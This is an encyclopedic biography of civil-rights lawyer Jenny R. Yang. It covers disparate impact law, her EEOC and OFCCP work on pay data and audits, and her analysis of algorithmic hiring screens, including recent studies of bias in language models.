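# Jenny R. Yang: civil-rights lawyer, EEOC chair and OFCCP director

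## Early career and the law of fair hiring tests

Jenny R. Yang is an American employment-discrimination lawyer. From 2014 to 2017 she chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal body that enforces laws against job discrimination. She later ran the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the Labor Department office that audits federal contractors' employment practices, and then worked in the Biden White House. Since March 2025 she has been a partner at Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents workers. She has spent much of her career on the methods employers use to decide whom to hire, pay and promote, from written police exams to software that scores applicants.

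Her main posts, in order:

- 1996–1997: law clerk to Judge Edmund Ludwig of the federal district court in eastern Pennsylvania
- 1997–1998: attorney at the National Employment Law Project
- 1998–2003: trial attorney in the Justice Department's Employment Litigation Section
- 2003–2013: associate, then partner, at the law firm Cohen Milstein Sellers & Toll
- May 2013–January 2018: EEOC commissioner (vice chair from April 2014, chair from September 2014 to January 2017)
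- 2018: fellow of the Open Society Foundations, working on protections for freelance and contract workers
- April 2019–2020: senior fellow at the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington
- January 2021–March 2023: director of the OFCCP
- April 2023–March 2024: Deputy Assistant to the President for Racial Justice and Equity
- March 2025–present: partner at Outten & Golden

Biographies of Yang disagree on some of these dates, but official pages and her own statements settle most of them. She was sworn in at the EEOC on May 13, 2013, after a unanimous Senate vote on April 25 (EEOC, 2013). Her chairmanship ended when President Trump named a colleague acting chair on January 25, 2017 (EEOC, *Victoria A. Lipnic*, 2017). She remained a commissioner until January 2018 (Outten & Golden, *Jenny R. Yang, Former EEOC Chair and OFCCP Director*, 2025), about six months past the end of her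 term. She joined the Urban Institute in April 2019, according to her written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Ensuring a Future That Advances Equity in Algorithmic Employment Decisions* (Yang, 2020). Her farewell letter to people who dealt with the OFCCP gives March 31, 2023, as her last day there and April 3 as her first at the White House (Yang, 2023). She left the White House post in March 2024, according to the National Association of Women Lawyers.

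### From law school to the Justice Department

Yang earned a degree in government from Cornell and, in 1996, a law degree from New York University, where she held a scholarship for students of public interest law. She traces her choice of career to her mother. In *Jenny R. Yang*, her profile at the firm Outten & Golden, she recalls her mother coming home drained from a workplace where she faced discrimination. Her mother complained, left, went to law school and became a judge.

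Yang spent a year with Judge Ludwig and then a year at the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, according to AllGov's *Officials*. At the project, she tried to enforce garment workers' labor rights. In 1998 she moved to the Employment Litigation Section of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, where she brought discrimination cases against state and local governments.

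The main statute in such cases is Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can violate it through disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. If a fire chief throws out women's applications, for example, the plaintiff has to prove that sex was the reason. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes one group and is not justified by the needs of the job. It requires no proof of intent.

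Police and fire departments were well suited to disparate impact cases because they gave all candidates the same exam and kept the scores. Yang told the House subcommittee that she and her colleagues challenged tests of reasoning, memory, math and reading that often excluded African American and Latino candidates who could have succeeded on the job. They also challenged tests of strength and stamina that screened out qualified women.

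### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Suppose a city gives a written exam to people applying to become police officers, and 60 of 100 applicants from one group pass, compared with 30 of 100 from another. Even though nobody at city hall intended this difference, a court would work through three steps, with the burden of proof shifting at each one.

The applicants who sue must first show the impact. The usual measure is the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the rates are 0.60 and 0.30, so the ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, well under 0.8. The second group would have needed 48 passes to reach the threshold.

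The rule is only a rule of thumb. In *United States of America v. City of Garland, Texas* (2004), a case about police and fire exams, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas noted that it is not the only measure. Courts also look at whether chance could explain the gap. With 100 people in each group, 60 passes against 30 is a difference of more than four standard deviations, which chance would produce roughly once in 50,000 tries. With ten people in each group, 6 passes against 3 gives the same ratio of 0.5 but proves very little by itself. The plaintiffs must also name the specific practice they object to and show that it caused the difference, which is easy for a single exam with a single pass mark.

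Now the city has to answer. It must prove that the exam is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". To be job-related, a test has to measure what the job requires, and the evidence for that is called validation. The court in Garland described three kinds:

- Criterion-related validation compares test scores with a measure of success, such as later performance ratings. If people who score high also do the job well, the test has predictive value.
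- Content validation compares the test with the work itself. A typing test for a secretary is the court's example.
- Construct validation covers tests of some abstract quality, such as general intelligence, that matters for doing the job well.

The standard reference on fair hiring tests is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the old Civil Service Commission adopted in 1978. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule and explain how employers should conduct each kind of validation study.

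Even if the city produces a good study, the applicants can still win by pointing to an alternative that serves the same business purpose with less impact. Suppose a slightly lower pass mark would let through 70 applicants from the first group and 58 from the second, raising the ratio to 0.83. If officers hired at the lower mark do the job as well, the city could lose. The Supreme Court applied the same idea in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a case about a prison system whose height and weight minimums screened out women applying to be guards. The system said it needed strong guards, and the Court replied that it could test strength directly.

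Two Justice Department suits from Yang's time there depended on the second step. Both involved the same exam, but they had opposite outcomes. They are the kind of case she described to Congress, though the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cases for Jenny R. Yang* does not list her as counsel in either. It does connect her with other department suits, including ones against the University of Guam and an Ohio county.

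The exam was the Alert, a multiple-choice test with 60 questions on reading comprehension and 100 on writing. The Delaware State Police used it with a pass mark of about 75 percent, and Black applicants passed at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. Nobody disputed that troopers need to read and write. In his ruling after trial, *United States of America v. The State of Delaware* (2004), Judge Kent Jordan accepted the test as valid and reliable but ruled against Delaware because of the pass mark. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware required the mark to reflect the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully, and Jordan found that a reasonable mark lay between 66 and 70 percent.

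Nine days later the court in Texas decided the Garland case in the city's favor, and the judge cited the Delaware decision as support. The city had used the Alert with a pass mark of 70 percent, along with two exams for firefighters. A gap of five percentage points in the pass mark for one test explains much of the difference between the two rulings, although the two courts were also under different appeals courts.

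Neither ruling means that the exam sorted applicants well near the passing score. Enrique Jemmott, a witness against Garland, had been a San Diego police officer for nine years when he scored 69.4 percent on the Alert, too low for the city to hire him. In Delaware, many applicants who failed later worked for other law enforcement agencies, including the Secret Service, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Wins Lawsuit Alleging Delaware State Police Engaged in Employment Discrimination* (2004). A valid test still turns away some people who can do the work, and the law allows this if the employer can defend its passing score. Resolving that question in court is slow and expensive, and the Garland case took six years and eleven expert witnesses.

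The Justice Department has since turned against this approach. In June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC has interpreted and applied them, and it specifically named the Uniform Guidelines. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, saying that the guidelines encourage employers to make decisions with race in mind. This concern has some basis, because a city that sees a ratio of 0.5 has a reason to look at the race of its applicants and could try to raise the ratio without improving the test. Defenders can answer that a better test can also raise the ratio, and that the employer's defense at the second step depends on the test's relevance to the job, not on meeting a quota.

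The opinion does not bind courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, warns that they can still face disparate impact claims because the opinion lacks the force of law. Congress wrote the job-relatedness defense and the test of alternatives into Title VII in 1991, and both remain there. The guidelines are less secure. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected that the EEOC would rescind its own interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027.

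### Class actions and *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*

Yang left the government in 2003 for Cohen Milstein, where she represented workers in class actions, lawsuits in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Two of her cases concerned women's pay and promotion. According to her profile at Outten & Golden, one recovered more than $72 million for about 29,000 women at a manufacturer, and the other settled for $175 million for about 70,000 women at a jewelry company. Each comes to roughly $2,500 per woman. Few women would hire a lawyer and a statistician and risk their jobs for that amount, so most of these claims would never reach a court without a class action.

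*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* was the largest of her cases. Betty Dukes worked at a Wal-Mart store in Pittsburg, California, as a cashier, a customer service manager and a greeter. In June 2001 she sued the company, alleging an unstated policy of favoring men in pay and promotion, according to Congressional Digest's *Sexual Discrimination at Wal-Mart* (2011). She and five other women asked to represent all the other women at the company. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the class had about 1.5 million current and former employees from 3,400 stores, according to Cooley's *The United States Supreme Court Reins In Employment and Other Class Actions*.

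Cohen Milstein was lead counsel. Lawdragon (2011) reported that the firm had put $5 million of lawyers' time and $2 million of other costs into the case, and its lawyers had about two million pages of documents to review. Joseph Sellers, who headed the firm's civil rights group, was its public face. Yang joined the firm two years after the suit began and was one of several lawyers on the case. *Capital News* (2013), in New York University's The Law School Magazine, says she "helped represent" the women.

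In the National Campaign to Restore Civil Rights' interview *Dukes v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*, given before the ruling, Yang said that women at Wal-Mart earned less than men in every major job, despite better performance scores and more seniority, and that the gap averaged $1,100 a year. She described a woman with a master's degree who asked why a newly hired seventeen-year-old boy earned more than she did, and whose manager told her that she didn't "have the right equipment". Yang was speaking as an advocate, and the evidence had not yet gone to trial.

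The legal difficulty was identifying what all these women had in common, since Wal-Mart had no exam or pass mark. The plaintiffs argued that the common practice was the lack of any standard, because the company left pay and promotion to store managers, most of them men, gave them no criteria and did not monitor the results. Wal-Mart replied that managers had made different decisions for different reasons, and that nothing connected those decisions.

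On June 20, 2011, the Supreme Court ruled for Wal-Mart, holding by five votes to four that the women had not proved a common company-wide policy of discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the "glue" holding together the reasons for all those decisions was missing, as Snell & Wilmer's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Landmark Decision Rejecting Class Certification* (2011) reported. All nine justices also agreed that the women had used the wrong type of class action to claim back pay. That type is meant for a single remedy that helps every member at once, such as an order to change company policy, and back pay differs from person to person. The ruling prevented the 1.5 million women from pursuing their claims together in this lawsuit, but the Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated.

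Yang had warned in the interview that a defeat would shield large companies from claims of widespread discrimination, because individuals could not afford to bring them alone. She doubted that government agencies could fill the gap, since they lacked money and often did not know about the problem. She also feared that companies would use the same arguments against the government's own cases, which used similar theories and statistics.

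In her 2020 testimony, Yang wrote that hiring by subjective judgment had kept discrimination going for years, and that workers could hardly fight it under existing law and the courts' requirements for approving a class action. She cited *Dukes* in support. A written exam gives plaintiffs a single practice to challenge and a pass rate for each group. When thousands of managers use their own judgment, plaintiffs can find equally large disparities and still fail to show that a single practice caused them.

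## Government service, 2013 to 2025

Yang joined the EEOC two years after *Dukes*. Many workers never reach the problem that ended that case, because they don't know that anyone has discriminated against them. A rejected applicant gets a form letter or no reply, and never sees the file of the person hired. According to the transcript in the House Committee on Education and Labor's *The Future of Work* (2021), Yang told a subcommittee in 2020 that the government matters so much in hiring cases because individuals "typically don't know why they weren't hired".

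Unequal pay is almost as hard to detect. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Compensation Data Collected Through the EEO-1 Form* (2023) gives the example of Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tire plant. She had worked there for nearly two decades when she learned from an anonymous note that men in the same job earned more. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that she had complained too late.

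In each of her enforcement posts, Yang wanted the government to collect information from employers and start investigations without waiting for a worker to complain.

### What the two agencies can do

Most EEOC cases begin with a charge, a formal complaint from a worker or applicant. The agency investigates, and if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law, it tries to negotiate a settlement. If that fails, it can sue or give the worker a notice that allows a private lawsuit. It cannot fine a company by itself.

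A commissioner's charge lets the EEOC open an investigation without a worker's complaint if one commissioner signs it. The EEOC's *Commissioner Charges* explains that anyone can send information to a field office, which can then draft a charge and pass it to the commissioners in rotation until one signs or all decline. A commissioner can also act alone. The EEOC investigates with its usual powers, including subpoenas, and the commissioner who signed must stay out of the later decision on whether the evidence shows a violation. Until Congress dropped the requirement in 1972, a commissioner needed reasonable cause before signing. Any finding now comes after the investigation.

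Commissioners seldom use their power to sign charges themselves. They signed 29 in the two full fiscal years of Yang's chairmanship, 2015 and 2016, while workers filed about 90,000 a year. From 2015 to 2024 they signed 169, and the agency filed only eight lawsuits based on such charges. Some investigations end in settlements, so the number of lawsuits understates the charges' effect. The agency can also open what it calls a directed investigation under the Equal Pay Act and the law against age discrimination, according to Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers.

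The OFCCP could act much more directly. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, barred federal contractors from discriminating and required the larger ones to keep written affirmative action plans. Companies accepted these terms when they took government money, so the office could audit them without suspecting wrongdoing. It picked contractors from its own lists and sent each a letter demanding its plan and its data on hiring, promotion and pay. Auditors looked for disparities and could then interview managers and visit the site. If they found a violation, the office sought an agreement, often with back pay. A contractor that refused could face a case before an administrative law judge and, at worst, lose its right to federal contracts.

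The OFCCP audited the software company Oracle in 2014, found pay disparities, and sued it in 2017 in a case worth about $400 million. In September 2020, four months before Yang took over the office, the judge ruled for Oracle because the office had not proved discrimination.

### The harassment task force

Workers know when they have been harassed, while job applicants may not know that they were rejected because of discrimination. Even so, the government hears about only a small part of workplace harassment. In January 2015, the EEOC under Yang set up the Select Task Force on the Study of Harassment in the Workplace, led by commissioners Chai Feldblum, a Democrat, and Victoria Lipnic, a Republican. Its 16 members included academics, lawyers for workers and for employers, and people from business, labor and advocacy groups.

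Feldblum and Lipnic published their report in June 2016. Almost a third of the charges the EEOC received in fiscal 2015 included an allegation of harassment, yet roughly three out of four people who experienced harassment never told a supervisor, a manager or a union representative. They expected disbelief, inaction or retaliation, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how common harassment is.

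Surveys give a better idea, but the results depend heavily on how researchers word the question. In representative samples, about 25 percent of women said they had experienced "sexual harassment" when researchers left the term undefined. When researchers asked about specific behavior, such as unwanted sexual attention, the figure rose to about 40 percent.

The co-chairs also concluded that much of the training of the previous 30 years had failed to prevent harassment because companies had designed it to avoid legal liability. They recommended trying workplace civility and bystander training, while acknowledging that researchers had not yet tested these much in ordinary workplaces. They listed conditions that raise the risk of harassment, such as isolated work and large differences in power, which employers can look for before anyone complains. The report came out 16 months before the #MeToo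 movement brought harassment to wide public attention.

### Pay data

Yang's most ambitious project at the EEOC concerned the EEO-1, an annual report that private employers with at least 100 workers, and certain smaller federal contractors, have filed since 1966. Employers count their workers by sex, race or ethnicity, and job category, but the form had never covered pay before Yang's project. The EEOC and the OFCCP share the results.

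In February 2016 the EEOC proposed adding pay data to the form, and the White House budget office approved a revised version that September. Ogletree (2016), another employers' law firm, set out the new requirements. Employers would sort workers into 12 pay bands within each of 10 job categories and 14 groups by sex and race or ethnicity. The new form would have 1,680 possible boxes (12 × 10 × 14), compared with 140 on the old one. Employers would report pay as the taxable income on each worker's annual W-2 tax form, and would also report hours worked.

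Suppose a company employs 50 men and 50 women as "professionals", and most of the men are two pay bands above most of the women. The company might have a good explanation, such as different occupations or more experience. But an investigator handling one woman's complaint would know to ask about the other 49 women. Yang said the data would help employers check their own pay practices and would strengthen enforcement (Schuman, 2016, *EEOC Announces Approval of Revised EEO-1 Report*).

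Employers objected to the cost and doubted that the data would be useful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the EEOC had published the plan without consulting employers and called the pay bands arbitrary. According to a summary on Mondaq, others argued that the job categories were too broad and that W-2 income could mislead. These were serious objections. A hospital's "professionals" include both doctors and nurses, and W-2 income rises with overtime, so two people on the same hourly rate can fall into different bands. Reporting hours helps account for overtime but doesn't fix the broad job categories.

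Employers were due to file the first pay data in March 2018. In August 2017, when Yang was still a commissioner but no longer chair, the budget office suspended the requirement. The National Women's Law Center and other groups sued. In March 2019 Tanya Chutkan, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that the office had not given an adequate reason for the suspension, and she reinstated the requirement. She then ordered the EEOC to collect pay data for 2017 and 2018.

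The EEOC finished in early 2020 and dropped the pay section almost immediately, saying the section's usefulness did not justify the burden. By then it put the cost to employers at more than $600 million a year, over ten times its 2016 estimate.

The EEOC had meanwhile asked the National Academies to assess the data's usefulness. According to the National Academies' summary, the reviewers focused on whether EEOC staff could use the data for a first look at a new charge. They found the data valuable because no other federal survey combined pay, occupation and demographics for individual employers. They also found significant problems with the coverage of employers, the definitions and the measurement of pay, and recommended fixing these before any new collection.

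At one unnamed Silicon Valley technology company in the review, Black men in the professionals category earned 51.3 percent less than white men, according to the business association NJBIA. At another, Hispanic women earned 52.3 percent less than white men. Both gaps were far larger than those at similar employers nearby. The figures do not prove discrimination, because "professionals" at a technology company can include both senior engineers and junior accountants. An investigator with no other lead would still want to start with those two companies, which the EEOC could not have identified without the pay data.

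DCI Consulting's *EEOC Shares Study on Pay Data Collection* reports that Charlotte Burrows, the EEOC's chair in 2022, said the study vindicated the pay data collection. The other commissioners were divided, and the agency did not resume the collection.

### Early meetings on hiring technology

The EEOC began to look at online hiring while Yang was a commissioner. At a public meeting about social media in March 2014, before she became chair, employers' representatives said that recruiting through sites such as LinkedIn had become common. A profile usually reveals a person's race, sex and approximate age, which a manager would never ask for on an application form. Renee Jackson, a lawyer who advised employers, suggested that companies have someone other than the decision-maker check profiles and pass on only relevant information, but a rejected candidate has no way of knowing whether a company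 did this.

In October 2016 Yang chaired a meeting on "big data", which covered software that predicts who will do well in a job. Kelly Trindel, an EEOC analyst, described a technology company that wants to hire people who fit its culture. If most of its successful employees are young white or Asian American men, software that learns from them will favor applicants who resemble them. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, also testified. Yang said such tools could reduce bias but also create new barriers.

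Yang told the House subcommittee in 2020 that the EEOC had started a task force on software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants when she was there, but "didn't have the capacity on staff" to understand fully how to evaluate it. She asked Congress for money to hire computer scientists and data scientists. Her testimony exposes a weakness in relying on the government to investigate unprompted, because the EEOC could open a commissioner's charge over such software and still have no one who could tell whether it worked fairly.

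### Running the OFCCP

The Biden administration appointed Yang director of the OFCCP in January 2021. Employers' lawyers expected her to focus on pay. The National Law Review's *Biden Appoints Jenny Yang as Director* (2021) raised the question of whether she would keep her predecessor Craig Leen's emphasis on transparency, certainty and efficiency for contractors. In March 2022 she replaced Leen's directives on those subjects with one that gave contractors less advance notice of an audit.

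Existing rules required contractors to examine their pay systems every year for disparities by sex, race and ethnicity. Another directive that month, Directive 2022-01, said that auditors could demand to see those analyses.

Contractors objected that they usually commissioned these analyses through lawyers so that attorney-client privilege would keep them confidential. If a company had to hand over a frank study, the study could be used as evidence against the company, so the safest response would be to investigate less. The directive suggested doing two analyses, one for the government and one for the lawyers, but companies would then have to pay for both.

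The OFCCP revised the directive in August 2022 and said it would not require privileged documents. A contractor could submit a redacted analysis, a separate analysis, or a sworn statement about when and how it had done the work. A contractor that had found problems still had to describe them and document its response. The objection was sound, and the compromise addressed most of it, but auditors who received only a sworn statement had to take much of the analysis on trust.

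In January 2022 Yang returned to the issue of hiring when she and Burrows launched the Hiring Initiative to Reimagine Equity (HIRE), a joint project of the OFCCP and the EEOC. They wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to jobs, promote job-related hiring practices and encourage fair use of hiring technology. HIRE held public discussions, including one on technology in September 2022, and published advice, but it imposed no new duties on employers.

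A change to the OFCCP's audit letter had more force. In November 2022, under Yang, the office proposed asking every audited contractor for information and documents on its recruiting, screening and hiring systems, including any use of artificial intelligence or algorithms. The budget office approved the new letter in August 2023, almost five months after Yang had left.

The question required contractors under audit to disclose what they used to screen applicants, who often cannot tell whether a person or a program turned them down. An auditor who found that few women passed the first stage could connect that result with a particular product and ask for the evidence behind the product. The question did not ban any software or require new validation studies.

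### At the White House

In April 2023 Yang became Deputy Assistant to the President for Racial Justice and Equity. She worked on policy on democracy, voting rights, racial justice, LGBTQIA+ rights and economic mobility, according to The Conference Board's *Jenny Yang*. President Biden signed a major executive order on artificial intelligence in October 2023, while she held this post, but her biography does not mention any role in that order or in other White House AI policy. Her documented government work on hiring technology was at the EEOC and the OFCCP.

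### What survives

President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on January 21, 2025, his second day back in office. In his order, he described affirmative action and diversity programs as a source of illegal preferences and told the OFCCP to stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action. Contractors still have to obey Title VII, but they no longer face routine federal audits for race and sex discrimination. Those audits had been the OFCCP's main work since the 1960s and the basis for Yang's directive on pay.

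OFCCP still exists, with 77 employees. It enforces two laws that protect people with disabilities and certain veterans, and it can still audit contractors under them (DirectEmployers, 2026). Its broadest power came from an executive order, so another president could revoke that power without a vote in Congress.

On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1, along with similar reports from unions, state and local governments, and schools. The reports typically cover more than 50 million employees at 73,000 companies, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026).

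The EEOC (2026) bases its proposal on the rule that the government may classify people by race only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means. The agency considers the EEO-1 too broad because it requires every large employer to sort its workers by race, even if no one has accused the employer of wrongdoing. It also fears that a company worried about an investigation will start hiring by race to improve its figures. The agency would keep its power to request records in a particular investigation.

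The other reason is cost. In a press release, the EEOC (2026) put the annual burden at almost $275 million for employers and almost $4 million for itself. It also said that more than two million employers have to file, which cannot be right because private companies with fewer than 100 workers mostly do not submit the form.

Yang, by then in private practice, defended EEO-1 reports in Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Plan to Cut Race, Sex Reports Carries Downsides for Agency* (2026). She recalled the EEOC's case against the retailer Bass Pro, which settled for $10.5 million in 2017. The agency's complaint cited EEO-1 reports showing "strikingly low representation" of minorities, and she found it hard to imagine anyone filing the case without them. She added that the reports can also spare employers trouble, because investigators who see no sign of a wider pattern can ask for less information.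 If companies stop collecting the data, the EEOC will not be able to get it from them later.

Annette Tyman, a lawyer for employers, disagreed in the same article. She considered the figures too general to affect enforcement directly and doubted that they were ever the decisive evidence in a case. She is probably right about trials, but the reports matter more at the start of an investigation. Under its current leadership, the EEOC is investigating Vallarta, a California supermarket chain, for allegedly failing to hire people who are not Hispanic. According to a magistrate judge's filing, the commissioner's charge began with the company's EEO-1 report, and no worker had complained.

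Some large employers also want to keep the form. At the public hearing, David Fortney of the Institute for Workplace Equality, which represents federal contractors, said his members had not seen the quotas the agency feared. He said the Labor Department had conducted more than 4,000 audits during Trump's first term, each using EEO-1 data, and had found no quotas. He also pointed out that the administration was demanding more detailed data from universities to detect discrimination. The EEOC's *Meeting of August 11, 2026* (2026) also records the opposite view from Fay Bencosme, who spoke as a private citizen. She argued that 60 years of official categories had led Americans to see one another as members of racial groups, and that the government could enforce civil rights without them.

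Fortney's evidence weakens the claim that the form leads to quotas, although an audit might miss a manager who quietly hires by race. The evidence does not address Bencosme's objection, which is to the classification itself and would apply even if no employer had ever misused the data.

Eight state and local civil rights agencies warned that they might have to request workforce demographic data from employers themselves, which could leave companies facing differing demands, according to StateScoop's *States push back on EEOC plan to end workforce demographic reporting* (2026). The EEOC received nearly 3,000 public comments by the August deadline. In November it was still preparing to end the collection, according to WGAU's *Trump nominates Justice Department official to an EEOC seat* (2026).

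## Her analysis of hiring algorithms and her proposed remedies

Yang set out her views on hiring software on February 5, 2020, in written and oral testimony to a House subcommittee on civil rights. She was then a fellow at the Urban Institute, which had hosted a meeting on the subject in October 2019 for about 50 people, including computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and employers. She discussed hiring software again in a 2021 law journal article, *Adapting Our Anti-Discrimination Laws to Protect Workers' Rights*.

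Her main concern was algorithmic screens, software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants. Some scan résumés, while others score online games and questionnaires or analyze a candidate's face and voice in a recorded interview. Yang did not want to ban them. She thought they could find capable people whom employers overlook because they lack a degree or the right connections. Her example was Catalyte, which uses online assessments to test for aptitude in software development. Its program had helped fast-food workers, truck drivers and people who had been in prison train for jobs at technology firms.

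Hiring by people is often unfair too. Yang told the subcommittee that a nonwhite or foreign-sounding name cut the chance of an interview by 40 to 50 percent. Her figure overstates the gap found in the best-known study she cited, by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. In that study, resumes with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, so resumes with Black-sounding names got about a third fewer. In an Urban Institute article during the COVID-19 pandemic, Yang put the reduction at 24 to 36 percent.

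### How a screen can go wrong

Many screening tools learn from records of past applicants or current employees, so they can repeat a company's old biases, as an EEOC analyst had warned at the 2016 meeting on big data. Yang described a tool that Amazon built to pick candidates for software developer and other technical jobs. It learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and Amazon scrapped it after it began to penalize résumés that mentioned all-women colleges or contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

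Deleting race and sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other facts can stand in for them. People who live near their work tend to stay longer, so a company trying to reduce turnover has a reason to favor nearby zip codes. Where neighborhoods are segregated, favoring those zip codes also sorts applicants by race. A screen that counts leaves of absence against applicants will tend to exclude women with caring responsibilities and people with disabilities.

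A screen can also pick up a pattern that has nothing to do with the work. Yang cited a résumé-screening service whose model's best predictors of success were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Chance alone will produce some patterns like this. If a company checks 1,000 facts about its employees, none of which affects performance, about 50 will appear to predict performance at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

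Yang told the subcommittee that she did not believe a correlation was enough to show that a screen is job-related. She wanted evidence that the trait being screened for causes good performance, or at least a sound theory of why it should. Whole Foods, for example, stopped using personality tests in 2007 after managers noticed that some people who passed lacked basic food-preparation skills.

Yang also worried that people would trust the results too much. A ranking looks precise even when the differences between candidates have nothing to do with performance, and a small change in the data can reorder the list. Newer tools add a version of this problem that she did not discuss. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, by having them write nearly one million summaries of invented résumés with names that suggested different races and genders. The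 names affected the evaluative wording much more than the facts. A recruiter who read only the summary would have trouble noticing this effect.

At the hearing, Yang first spoke about Kyle Behm, an engineering student who applied for hourly jobs at several large retailers in 2012. He had done similar work before. The applications included personality tests, with questions such as whether he agreed that "over the course of the day, I can experience many mood changes". Behm had bipolar disorder. A friend who worked at the supermarket chain Kroger told him he had scored "red" and the company would not hire him. Behm had died by the time of the hearing, and his father was campaigning against such tests.

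Behm's test was a questionnaire, so his case is better evidence about secrecy than about machine learning. Without his friend, he would not have known why Kroger rejected him. In her written testimony, Yang explained why it is hard to sue over an algorithmic screen. An employer can hide discriminatory intent among thousands of data points. To bring and prove a disparate-impact claim, an applicant needs to know how the screen treated many other people, but usually only the employer has that information, and the applicant gets a right to see it only by suing. The company that sells the software often refuses to explain it, citing intellectual property.

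### Lander's defense of the existing rules

Esther Lander, another witness, had been a senior lawyer in the Justice Department section where Yang started her career. By 2020 Lander was advising employers at the law firm Akin Gump. She told the subcommittee that she had no difficulty applying the 1978 Uniform Guidelines to the new tools, according to the House Committee on Education and Labor's transcript.

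Lander argued that the guidelines already deal with meaningless correlations, because they call for competent job analysis and test design. An employer could not defend a screen that learned to reject people from certain zip codes, even if zip code correlated strongly with performance. The guidelines also require a validation study to describe what the screen measures, so vendors could not "hide behind the so-called black box".

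In her written testimony to the House Committee on Education and Labor, Lander warned against treating every measurable gap as discrimination. If 50,000 people from each of two groups take a test, and 50 percent of one group and 51 percent of the other pass, the difference is tiny. Yet it is more than three standard deviations, so chance would rarely produce it. Under the guidelines, employers should consider the size of a gap as well as its statistical significance.

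Yang and Lander both said that employers remain responsible for software they buy, and both wanted screens to measure what the job requires. But Lander would accept a strong correlation with job performance if the traits measured came from an analysis of the job, while Yang wanted evidence or a theory of cause.

The weak point in Lander's argument is that the guidelines apply too late. She said herself that they apply only if a screen has an adverse impact. An applicant like Behm has no data to show one, so the duty to explain the screen may never arise. Pauline Kim, a legal scholar whose earlier work both witnesses cited, also considers existing anti-discrimination law inadequate for algorithms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026).

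Lander also said that there had been little litigation over these tools and that no published study showed they were more likely to discriminate than traditional employment tests. She added that tools measuring personality were far less likely to exclude protected groups than paper tests of cognitive ability. Yang agreed that personality tests had typically had less impact by race and ethnicity.

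In her written testimony, Yang answered a related argument, that the law should allow a somewhat biased screen if it is less biased than people. The legal test is whether a screen with a disparate impact is sufficiently job-related. An employer whose screen unfairly excludes women cannot defend it by showing that its managers used to exclude more of them. Yang was right about the law, but the comparison still matters for policy, because applicants will be worse off if regulators drive out software that is fairer than the managers who would replace it.

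### What later studies found

In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a major seller of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) cite the case in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* as a reason to test how language models choose between applicants.

The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

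The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, returned a yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often. In an earlier experiment with human employers, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favored women.

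A model that changes its answer because of an applicant's name is responding to something irrelevant to the job, whichever group benefits. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated résumé screening with language models and found significant discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men.

Removing names from résumés may reduce gender bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 Japanese-style résumés and found that all five favored women. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. This result may not count against Yang's warning about proxies, because the researchers signaled gender by swapping names, while real résumés also differ in colleges, hobbies and career gaps.

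These experiments used general-purpose models and invented applicants, but Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial screening tool and real applicants in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the company Pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database.

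Yang had objected to this kind of design because it can identify what a company's employees have in common without showing that the job requires it. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predicted performance, so they could not say whether the screens were job-related.

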